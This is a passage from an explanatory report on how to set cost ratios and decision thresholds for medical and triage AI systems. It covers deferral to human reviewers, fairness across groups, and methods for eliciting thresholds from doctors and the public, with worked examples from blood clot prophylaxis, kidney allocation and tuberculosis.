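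Analysts can also set a separate ratio for each patient. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) let benefit and harm vary from person to person, pointing out that Pauker and Kassirer assumed both were the same for everyone. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give every case its own cost, even where nobody can measure the harm directly. For online comments, they set a high cost where annotators agreed on whether a comment was toxic and a low cost where annotators were split. One model got 5.3% of comments wrong, but its cost-weighted error was only 1.8% because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators disagreed about. Using the costs in training brought inconsistent gains.

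Costs drawn from votes measure how clear-cut a case is, not how much harm an error does. Doctors might well disagree about a heart attack with unusual symptoms. The case would then get a low cost, even though missing the heart attack could be fatal.

### Premise 2: errors add up, whoever bears them

In the earlier example of 1,000 callers, 100 emergencies and a threshold of 10%, suppose half the callers live in the north of the city and half in the south, with 50 emergencies in each half. One assistant catches 40 emergencies and causes 90 unnecessary trips in each half. A second assistant also catches 40 in each half, but all 180 of its unnecessary trips involve callers in the south. Both assistants have a net benefit of 0.060, so a hospital that looked only at this figure would have no reason to prefer either.

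Calculated separately for each half, the rival's net benefit is 0.080 in the north and 0.040 in the south. This difference alone doesn't prove that the rival is unfair. If people in the south were older and more often ill, a well-calibrated assistant with one threshold for everyone would send more of them in, and each would have a risk that the hospital thinks justifies the trip. But emergencies are equally common in both halves, so the rival either overestimates the risk in the south or has less useful information about people there, and the hospital should find out which.

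One defence of adding up errors across people is that callers don't know beforehand whether they will be the one with the emergency or one of the nine who travel for nothing, so each can accept the trade-off for their own sake. This defence works only if callers have roughly similar chances of gaining and losing.

Kidney transplants are a harder case for a single cost ratio. In the United States, patients receive offers of a deceased donor's kidney in order of priority, but the organisation placing the kidney may skip the order if it expects the kidney to go to waste otherwise. The recipient gains, but the patients who were ahead lose their turn. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing socioeconomic differences among the people who receive these kidneys. A single cost for skipping the order doesn't account for which patients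 are skipped. One remedy is to set a separate limit, for example that no group may be worse off than under present practice, and to maximise net benefit only among the policies that meet it.

### Premise 3: there are only two actions

Nixon and colleagues note that Pauker and Kassirer's framework allows two states of the patient and two actions. A real assistant could also pass the caller to a nurse. Count an unnecessary trip as a loss of 1, a missed emergency as a loss of R (the cost ratio) and a call with the nurse as a loss of d. If the nurse is always right, the expected losses at probability p are:

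- stay: p × R
- go: 1 − p
- defer to the nurse: d

Deferring is better than staying when p is above d/R, and better than going when p is below 1 − d. There are now two thresholds, as there are for a doctor who can order a test first. With a cost ratio of 9 and a call that is a fifth as bad as an unnecessary trip (d = 0.2), the assistant should defer when p is between 2.2% and 80%. This range shrinks as d rises, until at d = 0.9 both thresholds equal the original 10%. If both errors are equally bad, the thresholds are d and 1 − d, which is Chow's rule from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out this rule for systems that may decline to answer.

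Nurses make mistakes too. Böttcher and Felder give formulas for the range in which a diagnostic test is worth doing, and a nurse's opinion can be treated as a test. If Se and Sp are the nurse's sensitivity and specificity, the formulas become

lower threshold = (1 − Sp + d) / (1 − Sp + Se × R)

upper threshold = (Sp − d) / (Sp + (1 − Se) × R)

Waiting for the nurse may also harm people who do have an emergency. The table shows how much these complications matter at a cost ratio of 9.

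| The nurse | Defer above | Defer below |
|---|---|---|
| Always right; a call costs 0.2 unnecessary trips | 2.2% | 80% |
| Catches 90% of emergencies and clears 80% of other callers; same cost | 4.8% | 35% |
| Always right, but the delay costs a person with an emergency as much as 3 unnecessary trips | 3.2% | 21% |

If delay is dangerous, a caller with a 25% risk should go straight to the emergency department, even though the nurse would give the right answer. Sending every uncertain case to a human is therefore not always the cautious choice.

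Vickers and colleagues subtract the harm of a test from net benefit, and the same deduction works for deferral. If a call is as harmful as 0.2 unnecessary trips, it offsets 0.2/9, or 1/45, of the benefit of catching an emergency. If the assistant defers 100 of 1,000 callers, the deduction is 100/1,000 × 1/45, or about 0.002. A hospital that cannot quantify the harm of a call can limit the number of calls instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that sets two limits on how often the system may abstain and finds the pair of thresholds that meets them. Neither approach covers every risk of deferral. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists over-reliance on imperfect experts and unclear accountability among those risks.

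So far p has been known, and the system has deferred because neither action was good enough. A system may also need to defer because its estimate of p is uncertain, and the kidney study by Pollack and colleagues deals with this problem. Their models predict the probability, here called p, that one of the first 100 offers of a kidney will succeed. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order has a cost of 1, because the organ may go to waste. Needlessly taking an easy-to-place kidney out of order has a cost of β, which they set at 0.5. The expected cost is 1 − p for keeping to the order and βp for skipping it, so skipping is better when p is below 1/(1 + β), or two thirds. In this report's terms, the condition is being hard to place, the cost ratio is 2 and the threshold probability is one third. Pollack and colleagues label the two errors the other way round, because they treat easy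 placement as the positive result.

The system uses two models with human-readable rules, and each gives a 99% confidence interval for p. A model makes a recommendation only if its whole interval is on one side of two thirds. For one type of poor-quality kidney, one model's interval runs from 3% to 7%, so it recommends skipping the order. For another type, the interval runs from 49% to 71%, so it abstains. The system acts if both models make the same recommendation, or if one makes a recommendation and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if their recommendations conflict.

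In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the system deferred 6.5%. Its average cost was 9.1% higher than that of a more complex model whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The complex model also stood in for the human reviewer on the deferred kidneys, so the test does not show how well people would have handled them. The complex model was right about 70% of the deferred kidneys but only about 65% of those on which just one of the two readable models had made a recommendation, so the deferred kidneys were not the hardest. The system acted on those single recommendations and was right 57% to 61% of the time. Requiring both readable models to agree would have avoided these errors but raised deferrals to about 21%.

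This rule has no explicit cost of deferral. The confidence level serves that purpose instead, since 95% intervals would be narrower and generally lead to fewer deferrals. Choosing the level therefore expresses a second preference that β does not include.

A cost ratio also cannot correct the records a model learns from. Here, the records show which kidneys patients and surgeons accepted, not which they should have accepted. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent built on GPT-6 to compare 113 of the learned rules with medical research. The agent proposed reversing eight of them, six because recent studies suggest that a kidney with acute injury does not necessarily fail sooner after transplant. The check was exploratory, and the agent chose the literature itself.

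### Premise 4: people want to maximise expected utility

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether doctors do. They surveyed 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, about two illnesses. Most had treated the first, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), but most had not treated the second, a possible relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia. Each illness came in three versions that varied the benefit of treatment relative to its harm. The probability of an embolism was always 50%. Before the first version, the survey also stated the probability above which treatment was justified.

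The researchers compared the answers with three models. The expected-utility model calculates the threshold from published benefits and harms. The regret model uses the same formula, but takes benefit and harm from each physician's answers on a regret rating scale. The dual-processing model combines the calculated threshold with the physician's ratings, on the theory that people decide partly by analysis and partly by intuition.

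| Version | Physicians who would treat (of 41) | Agreed with expected utility | Agreed with regret | Agreed with dual processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, standard | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Embolism, lower benefit relative to harm | 16 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Embolism, higher benefit relative to harm | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Leukaemia, standard | 27 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukaemia, lower benefit relative to harm | 8 | 8 | 25 | 40 |
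| Leukaemia, higher benefit relative to harm | 36 | 36 | 23 | 33 |

Physicians treated less often when treatment did less good relative to its harm, as any threshold model predicts. Overall, the dual-processing model fitted best. The odds that a decision agreed with it were 2.61 times the odds for expected utility and 1.75 times the odds for regret. (The paper prints these two ratios the wrong way round, as their confidence intervals show.) The advantage of regret over expected utility was borderline (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.056).

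These results are weaker evidence against expected utility than they seem. In every row, the number of physicians who agreed with the expected-utility model equals the number who would treat, so the model recommended treatment in all six versions. It failed mainly where physicians withheld a more harmful treatment. The regret and dual-processing models had the advantage of using each physician's own ratings. Since the regret model has the same formula as expected utility, physicians who follow it could be maximising expected utility with their own values instead of published ones. The survey does show that physicians may reject a ratio calculated from the literature even when told what it recommends.

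De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations put the treatment threshold for tuberculosis of the lungs at 2% to 3%, while most physicians give a figure between 20% and 50%. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of about 30 to 50 and 1 to 4, respectively. One explanation they offer is that clinicians consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from the disease.

Djulbegovic and colleagues, in *The threshold model revisited*, argue that such gaps arise partly from misuse of the formula. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking an anticoagulant. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. Treating the next clot as the disease gives an implausible threshold of 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071), or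 83%. The mistake is to count the new clot twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of preventing it. The patient's tendency to form clots is already certain, so the threshold should apply to the risk of another clot:

threshold = preference weight × added risk of bleeding / relative risk reduction

The preference weight measures how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For a patient who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3%. An AI system that predicts a future event, such as a heart attack within a month, needs a threshold of this kind.

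Preference weights let the formula reflect personal values, but someone still has to decide whose values to use. A doctor who would feel responsible for a death from tuberculosis drugs may want to be 30% sure of the diagnosis before prescribing them. The patient could die from the disease or the drugs and may see no reason to prefer one death to the other. A system that copied the doctor's threshold would build the doctor's sense of responsibility into a decision where the patient bears both risks.

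### Premise 5: the harms can be traded

Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which some patients would accept no extra bleeding to prevent a clot. In practice, a large finite weight leads to the same choice. With the figures above, anyone who considers a bleed more than 17 times as bad as a clot has a threshold above 100% and will never take the drug.

Others object on principle that no amount of saved inconvenience can justify letting someone die, so no number of unnecessary trips adds up to one missed heart attack. Part of the answer is that unnecessary trips also fill waiting rooms and delay other people's care. If one unnecessary trip in 100,000 delayed someone else's treatment long enough to kill them, a hospital that accepted a million unnecessary trips to prevent one death would cause about ten. Either choice would then lead to deaths, and an objection to trading lives for convenience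 is not a reason to avoid comparing them.

This reply doesn't cover cases where the lesser harm really is trivial. Suppose the hospital sets a cost ratio of a million to one. The threshold is then about one in a million, and it is hard to gather enough evidence to show that a model meets it. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model is better than acting on everyone only if the condition is rarer than the threshold among the people it clears. Here, fewer than one in a million of the callers who stay at home must have an emergency. If the hospital follows up n of these callers and finds no emergency, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need to follow three million callers without finding a miss. Few medical models have had a test of that size, and nobody can check a caller's predicted risk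 of one in two million.

A fixed rule may then work better than a threshold. The assistant can follow the rule "Always send in someone who has collapsed with chest pain" without estimating a probability, and staff can easily check whether it does. The near-zero threshold for unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis is in effect a rule to treat them all.

Fixed rules work only if they name something the assistant can observe. "Never miss a heart attack" doesn't do this, and because no caller's risk is exactly zero, obeying it would mean sending everyone in. No policy can satisfy both that rule and "never send in a healthy person." Even a rule about collapse with chest pain has unclear cases, such as a caller who felt faint and had some tightness in the chest. Someone has to decide how doubtful a case must be before the rule no longer applies, which again means weighing the risk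 of missing an emergency against the risk of sending in a healthy person.

### When one ratio is enough

A single ratio works best for a narrow decision, such as whether an adult with new chest pain should go to the emergency department now. It is adequate under these conditions:

- **Severity:** missed cases are about equally harmful on average at every predicted risk near the threshold.
- **Distribution:** the system does better than present practice in each group that might bear more of the errors.
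- **Actions:** no one can review the case in time, or review costs so much that few cases would justify it.
- **Values:** the people who bear the harms still accept the ratio after seeing how many missed cases and unnecessary actions it would produce.
- **Evidence:** there are enough cases near the threshold to check the system's calibration there.

An assistant that takes calls about every kind of symptom will not meet the severity condition. It could use one ratio for chest pain and another for injuries, and hand the call to a nurse when the estimated probability falls within a set range. A fixed rule could cover the few callers who should seek care in person regardless of the estimate, such as someone struggling to breathe.

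## Drawing thresholds from people

A hospital that has decided to use a single cost ratio still has to estimate it. The ratio depends on how people value the outcomes, so the hospital has to ask them or watch what they do. Different methods can give very different answers, even from the same people.

For example, hospital patients who lie in bed for days can develop venous thromboembolism (VTE), a clot in a vein that may travel to the lungs and kill. Injections of heparin, an anticoagulant, make clots less likely but cause some bleeding. Guidelines recommend this preventive treatment, called prophylaxis, only for patients at "high risk", but don't specify what probability counts as high. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated this threshold in several ways, using the records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals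 and a survey of 214 doctors. The estimates ranged from 0.3% to 5.4%.

### Asking for a number

The most direct method is to ask for the threshold itself. Mittman and colleagues asked doctors what probability of a clot they would consider high risk, and the doctors answered on a slider from 0% to 10%. The median answer was 5%, which needs no conversion.

The slider may have influenced that result. Its midpoint was also 5%, so a doctor with no firm view could have left it near the middle, and nobody could answer above 10%. The question was also about what counts as high risk, which may differ from the risk at which the doctor would prescribe. More generally, *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) cites research showing that physicians estimate patients' risks poorly and dislike putting numbers on them.

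Boland and Lehmann also cite a study from Rwanda as evidence that intuitive thresholds differ from observed ones, but that study, by De Rooij and colleagues, compared intuitive thresholds with calculated ones. Its 28 participants intuitively put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at 52.5%. The threshold formula gave 2.8% when the researchers used the participants' own estimates of the harms, 11.9% when they also included cost and regret, and 2.7% when they used published estimates of the harms. Since 2.8% and 2.7% are so close, the participants seem to have known the facts. Their intuitive threshold was higher either because they combined those facts badly or because they cared about things the formula left out.

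A second method is to ask respondents how many people they would treat to help one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* frames this as the number of people without tuberculosis a clinician would treat to save one person who has it. The answer is the ratio of the harm of missing a case to the harm of a needless treatment, so an answer of nine means a threshold of 10%. A respondent who counts everyone treated will say ten and mean the same thing, so the question has to specify whether to include the person who has the disease.

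Prevention needs another step, because the treatment doesn't work for everyone. Mittman and colleagues asked for the largest number of patients the doctor would treat to prevent one clot. Call the answer N, and let r be the share of the risk that treatment removes. Treating N people who each have a risk p prevents N × p × r clots. At the threshold this equals one, so

p_t = 1/(N × r)

The median answer was 50, and the paper uses an r of 46%. The threshold should therefore be 1/(50 × 0.46), or 4.3%, but the paper prints 5.4%. That figure seems to be left over from a preprint, *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which used an r of 37%, since 1/(50 × 0.37) is 5.4%. The preprint wrongly describes the calculation as 1/N multiplied by r, which would give 0.74%. That formula would give a useless drug a threshold of zero, when a less effective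 drug should require a higher patient risk to justify it.

The 37% may be a mistake. One of the preprint's two sources for it is the MEDENOX trial. According to *Current Trends in Venous Thromboprophylaxis for Inpatient Care*, 5.5% of MEDENOX patients on the standard dose of the drug developed clots, compared with 14.9% on placebo. So the drug removed 63% of the risk, and 37% is the share that remained. With a 63% reduction, the threshold would be 3.2%. *Estimated Impact of Model-Guided Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis versus Physician Practice* puts the reduction in clots with symptoms at 27% to 52% across trials, which gives thresholds from 7.4% down to 3.8%. All these thresholds reflect the same preference among the doctors and differ only because the estimates of how well the drug works differ.

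People also find the question hard. The answers ran from 1 to 1,000, even after the researchers had removed two higher ones, 2,000 and 1,000,000. With r at 46%, an answer of 1 or 2 implies a threshold above 100%, so anyone who gave it had probably misunderstood the question. The middle half of the doctors answered between 20 and 100, which corresponds to thresholds from 10.9% down to 2.2%.

### Choices and gambles

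Many people find it easier to choose between two options than to name a number. The threshold technique therefore asks for choices, raising the risk of one option until the respondent switches to the other. Corazolla, Eskes and colleagues (2024), in *Different diseases, different needs*, used it with 85 people who had a rare inherited metabolic disease or whose child had one. Respondents chose between gene therapy and their present care. If they chose gene therapy, the next question raised its risk, and if they refused, it lowered the risk. Three choices narrowed the risk each respondent would tolerate to an interval. For example, someone who accepts a 5% chance of severe side effects but refuses a 10% chance has a tolerance between the two.

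For the emergency assistant, an interviewer could instead vary the chance of an emergency. A person who would stay at home at 10% and go in at 20% has a threshold between those figures, which means they consider a missed emergency between 4 and 9 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

The first number people see can pull their answers towards it. Corazolla and colleagues gave everyone in a disease group the same first choice, based on published trials, so their results cannot show how strong this effect was. Starting half the respondents at a low number and half at a high one would reveal it. The technique also changes only one risk at a time. A patient might accept a 10% chance of severe side effects, or a high chance of needing extra medication, but not both together.

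The standard gamble measures the utilities in the threshold formula one at a time. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, staying at home with no emergency, and 0 to the worst, a missed emergency. The respondent then compares an unnecessary trip that is certain to happen with a gamble that has a probability q of the best outcome and 1 − q of the worst. The utility of the trip is the value of q at which the respondent has no preference between the two. A second gamble measures the utility of an emergency that doctors treat in time.

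Suppose the answers are 0.99 for the unnecessary trip and 0.90 for the treated emergency. The harm of an unnecessary trip is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, and the benefit of catching an emergency is 0.90 − 0, or 0.90. The threshold is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or 1.1%. If the respondent had said 0.98 for the trip, a difference few people could feel, the threshold would have doubled to 2.2%.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, add that the standard gamble takes a long time, is hard to understand and can give biased results, as does the time trade-off, a related method in which people say how much life they would give up for better health. One predictable bias in the gamble is that a person who hates gambling with a life will insist on a very high q before accepting. The unnecessary trip then looks almost harmless and the threshold comes out too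 low.

### Rating the two errors

Tsalatsanis and colleagues propose a quicker method. The physician rates two regrets on a scale from 0 to 100. The first is the regret of failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need (omission), and the second is the regret of giving one that the patient did not need (commission). The threshold is

p_t = 1/(1 + regret of omission / regret of commission)

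A physician who answers 60 and 30 considers the omission twice as bad, so the threshold is 1/3, or 33%. The ratio of the two ratings expresses a trade-off that a single rating scale cannot. Tsalatsanis and colleagues also show that comparing strategies by expected regret gives exactly the net-benefit formula, so a threshold from regret ratings can be used directly on a decision curve.

The paper wrongly states that a physician who would feel no regret about unnecessary treatment has a threshold of 100%. The formula implies that the threshold shrinks towards zero as the regret of commission does, because the physician has less reason to avoid treating. A program that used the paper's figure would withhold treatment from everyone, although the physician would want to treat them all.

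The scale is also too coarse for low thresholds. With whole numbers, the lowest threshold above zero is 1/101, or about 1%, which requires ratings of 100 and 1. A doctor who rates a missed clot 100 and a needless injection 10, meaning only that the injection is minor, ends up with a threshold of 9%.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes a version for groups. Participants list and discuss the harms of each type of error, then each participant divides 100 points among those harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of false positives. The researchers tried this with 95 postgraduate students, most of them medical doctors, and saw several biases. Stories about real patients could lead participants to give a harm extra points. Some participants argued for giving death a heavy weight even where the wrong decision would rarely cause it.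 The researchers also suspect that a facilitator would shift the threshold by adding more harms for one type of error.

### Inferring a threshold from decisions

The methods so far rely on what people say, but a threshold can also be estimated from what they do. Mittman and colleagues estimated each patient's risk of a clot with a prediction model, then used logistic regression to find the risk at which half the patients received prophylaxis. In the regression, the log-odds of treatment are a + b × risk, so the odds are even at a risk of −a/b, which came to 1.25%.

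This figure fits the doctors' behaviour poorly. They gave prophylaxis to 61% of patients, but only 26% had a risk above 1.25%. The fitted curve implies that fewer than half of the patients below that risk received it, so the total could reach 61% only if almost half of them and almost everyone above 1.25% did. A smooth curve can hardly rise that abruptly. If the doctors had simply treated the 61% of patients at highest risk, their threshold would have been below 0.9%, because only 35% of patients were above that level. The same records therefore support at least two quite different thresholds.

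Past decisions also reflect guidelines, habit and software. The preprint by Mittman and colleagues covers a period when the hospitals' computer system included a calculator that labelled patients above 0.75% as high risk. Doctors who used the calculator gave prophylaxis to 48% of their patients, compared with 76% for doctors who declined to use it. The users' inferred threshold was 0.55%. The calculator's designers influenced that threshold, so an AI system trained to match it would partly be copying the calculator.

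A record of prescriptions also hides how sure the doctor was. Boland and Lehmann designed a method that lets doctors be unsure. They showed glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised pressure in the eye, which can lead to glaucoma and blindness. The specialists saw each patient's risk factors but not the calculated risk, and rated how likely they were to recommend treatment on a seven-point scale. Boland and Lehmann grouped the answers into "no", "unsure" and "yes". For each doctor they then fitted two curves with the same slope β, one for the probability of answering at least "unsure", with intercept α_U, and one for the probability of answering "yes", with intercept α_Y. The doctor's threshold is the risk at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely:

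threshold = −(α_U + α_Y) / (2β)

Across 56 specialists, the average threshold was a 23% risk of glaucoma within five years, and the most common values were between 10% and 20%. For the three specialists who never recommended treatment, Boland and Lehmann set the threshold halfway between the riskiest case and 100%, which pulls the average up. They find some reassurance in earlier expert opinion, which had suggested 15%, and a decision analysis, which had suggested 10%. This is weak support, because glaucoma specialists may well have read those recommendations.

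The method doesn't ask doctors for probabilities, but it assumes that their own risk estimates roughly match the calculator's. If a doctor believes that a patient with a calculated risk of 10% really has a risk of 20%, and is unsure whether to treat, the method records a threshold of 10% even though the doctor's own threshold is 20%. The method can therefore record a doctor's error in judging risk as a preference.

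### Comparing the thresholds for clots

Mittman and colleagues also derived thresholds without asking doctors. A decision analysis added up the effects of prophylaxis in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure that combines length and quality of life. It gave one threshold at which treatment costs $100,000 per QALY gained and another at which treatment starts to do more good than harm, regardless of cost. The Youden index gave a third. The fourth came from the Padua score, a checklist on which four or more points counts as high risk, and was the share of patients with exactly four points who developed a clot.

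The last column of the table converts each threshold to the scale of the second survey question, using 1/(p_t × 0.46).

| Approach | Threshold | Patients at high risk | Patients treated per clot prevented, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% | 725 |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% | 242 |
| Decision analysis, $100,000 per QALY | 1.0% | 30% | 217 |
| Doctors' prescribing | 1.25% | 26% | 174 |
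| Padua score of 4 | 1.5% | 19% | 145 |
| Survey, probability | 5% | not given | 43 |
| Survey, number treated | 5.4% as printed, 4.3% as recalculated | 3.4% at 5.4% | 50 |

Mittman and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.9% and 1.5%, where four of the approaches fall. But the Youden index and the Padua score don't take anyone's preferences into account, so their agreement with the others is weak evidence about values. The cluster was also lower in the preprint, which used different patients. There the Youden index and the Padua score both gave 0.52%, prescribing gave 0.55%, and the recommended range was 0.5% to 1%. The doctors' survey answers were the same in both versions. Within the recommended range, only the decision analysis threshold of 1.0% comes from explicitly weighing harms, and it depends on the price put on a QALY.

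The doctors said they would treat 50 patients to prevent one clot, but they prescribed as if they would treat 174. At a threshold of 5.4%, fewer than 4% of patients would have received prophylaxis, whereas 61% did.

Although the two survey questions produced close medians, the preprint finds no relationship between individual doctors' answers to them (correlation −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.09). Doctors who gave a high probability for the first question were no more likely than others to give a small number for the second. The faulty conversion cannot explain this, because multiplying every answer by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. A few extreme answers might explain it, since an answer of 1 converts to a threshold 50 times as high as an answer of 50 does. Comparing ranks would be less sensitive to such answers. Mittman and colleagues suspect that many doctors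 think of risk as a category that a patient is either in or not, and so have no number in mind. If so, they had to invent a number for each question.

### Choosing between classifiers

Developers of automated systems can avoid probabilities by asking people to choose between systems. Hiranandani and colleagues introduced this approach, metric elicitation, in 2019. The user sees how many correct and wrong decisions each of two classifiers would make and picks the one they prefer. Each choice narrows the range of possible values for how much worse the user considers one type of error than the other.

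With a 5% cutoff, the emergency assistant from the earlier example catches 90 emergencies per 1,000 callers and causes 300 unnecessary trips. The figures are 80 and 180 at 10%, and 60 and 80 at 20%. Moving from 10% to 5% catches 10 more emergencies for 120 more trips, so a hospital that prefers to stay at 10% considers a missed emergency less than 12 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Moving from 20% to 10% catches 20 more emergencies for 100 more trips, so a hospital that prefers 10% considers a missed emergency more than 5 times as bad. These two answers place the hospital's threshold between 7.7% and 16.7%. Asking about cutoffs inside that range would narrow it further.

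*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a search procedure. With two kinds of error, the score is w × true positives + (1 − w) × true negatives, both as shares of all cases. If p is the probability that a person is a positive case, the best classifier for this score flags that person when w × p is at least (1 − w) × (1 − p). This simplifies to p being at least 1 − w, so the weight on true negatives is the threshold probability. The program builds the best classifiers for five weights spread across the current range, asks the user to compare neighbouring ones, and keeps the half of the range that fits the answers. Ten rounds of four questions locate the threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point, and four rounds narrow it to about six points. The same search can find the weight of a system's price or speed, with another 40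 questions for each.

Bhateja and colleagues tested the procedure only on synthetic data, with a simulated user who always answered correctly, and it recovered the true weights almost exactly. Real users make mistakes, especially in the later rounds, when the two classifiers are nearly equal. A wrong answer can make the program discard the half of the range that contains the true weight, and it never searches that half again.

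### False alarms in passenger screening

European Union law requires computer analysis of airline booking data to find passengers who may be terrorists or serious criminals. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) asked 1,550 adults in Finland how many false alarms such a system should be allowed to cause. Each respondent read about one screening of 200 passengers, by air or by sea. The computer flagged up to four real suspects and between 1 and 30 innocent people, whose personal information the police then examined. The respondent chose whether to prioritize finding criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts.

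A single answer of this kind gives only a bound on the acceptable number of false alarms. A respondent who saw 10 false alarms and put security first would accept more than 10, while one who put privacy first would accept fewer. Wernick and colleagues combined the bounds with interval regression, a method for data in which each value is known only to lie in a range. The acceptable number was 25.8 false alarms per 200 passengers for air travel and 22.1 for sea travel. If the police checked that share of passengers on flights to and from the EU, they would examine about 140,000 people a day.

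We cannot derive a cost ratio from these figures, because a cost ratio depends on both kinds of error and the survey never showed respondents how many suspects the system had missed. The number of suspects the system found made no detectable difference to their answers. Twenty-six false alarms amount to 6.5 per suspect if the system finds four suspects, but no cost ratio could justify them if it finds none. Respondents who accept the same number of false alarms in both cases are probably expressing a general attitude to security. Wernick and colleagues also suspect that people discount privacy violations they expect to happen to somebody else, and they note that Finns trust their police unusually strongly.

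### Outcomes of heart transplant allocation

Surveys about organ transplants often ask which of two patients should come first. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses means with ends. In their view, people should say what they want the whole system to achieve, and a computer should work out which patients to prioritise to achieve it.

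Their survey therefore asked participants to compare the yearly results of two imaginary systems for allocating donor hearts. In one pair, the second system gained 2,447 more years of life and had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list. But it performed 95 fewer transplants overall and 55 fewer among people from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either system or answer "too close to call". A program picked each new pair to narrow down the weights the participant gave to six goals. The 26 participants, from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each, though one needed only 17 and another 74.

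The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for each of the other goals. The program first rescaled every goal to run from 0 to 1, so a goal's weight measures the importance of moving across its full original range, and a different range would change the weight. Comparing the weights therefore requires knowing how many years of life or how many deaths each range covers.

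Zilberstein and colleagues then tested the weights on 10 further questions per participant that the program had not used. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. This rose to 91.2% when the researchers ignored disagreements over pairs of systems whose weighted scores were within 0.1 of each other, so these near-ties accounted for most of the misses. Among the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers, while language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79.2%.

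The study is also relevant to metric elicitation. In simulations with unreliable answers, a method that searched for one weight at a time lost the most accuracy, and the new method had 30% less error. The new method's first stage keeps every combination of weights that roughly fits the answers so far, so one wrong answer does less damage. The results do not show what patients or surgeons want, because the participants were academics and the analysis left out everyone who quit early.

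### Checking an elicited threshold

A survey answer may reflect a stable preference or something the respondent made up on the spot. The simplest way to find out is to ask again. In the pilot study that used 100 points, one group of eight set the threshold for treating drug-resistant tuberculosis at 60.7%, then at 51.8% after weighing the harms again. These thresholds imply that the group first judged a missed case about two thirds as bad as a needless treatment, then almost equally bad. When the second round comes straight after a discussion, answers may also change because people have found good reasons to change their minds, so asking again some weeks later, without a reminder of the first answer, is a better test of stability.

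A person's preference should also stay the same when the question is worded differently. "At what chance of an emergency should someone go in?" and "How many unnecessary trips would you accept to catch one emergency?" measure the same threshold, so a respondent who answers 10% to the first should answer nine to the second. If the two answers imply very different thresholds, the interviewer can point this out and ask which answer the person wants to keep. A survey that uses a slider should give some respondents a different range to check whether their answers shift with the midpoint.

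Two different methods should also roughly agree for each person, not just on the median, since the doctors' medians matched even though the correlation was almost zero. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* shows that some disagreements are systematic. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, dividing points gave thresholds of 50% to 61%, but the students' decisions about written cases implied 36%. For isolating people with possible COVID-19, the figures were 43% and 24%. The researchers suggest that the principle "first do no harm" carries more weight in a group discussion. That does not establish which threshold is right, so a hospital with such results still has a range of thresholds rather than a single one.

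The most useful check is to show people what would happen if their threshold were used. Mittman and colleagues calculated this for blood clots, assuming that patients at high risk of bleeding would never receive prophylaxis.

| Threshold | Eligible patients treated | Clots per 1,000 patients | Major bleeds per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prophylaxis | 0% | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| 5.4% | 2% | 12.1 | 5.3 |
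| 1.5% | 14% | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| 1.0% | 25% | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.6 |

A doctor who named 5% might not have realised that this threshold would prevent only about one clot in 25. The same doctor might also hesitate at the bottom row, where treating everyone instead of stopping at 0.9% means injecting 1,035 more patients for each clot or bleed avoided. If doctors change their answer after seeing the table, the new answer is better evidence of what they want, because they now know the consequences. The figures have to come from the hospital's own patients, since the same threshold has different consequences where clots are more common. They should also show both errors, which the passenger survey did not.

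After all this, respondents may still be left with a range of thresholds. How much that matters depends on how many patients fall inside it. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* observes that most patients who might have tuberculosis have either a low or a high probability of it, so few are near the threshold and a rough figure is enough. But for clots, moving the threshold from 0.9% to 1.5% cuts the share of patients classed as high risk from 35% to 19%, so a hospital that leaves that range open has not decided what to do for about one patient in six.

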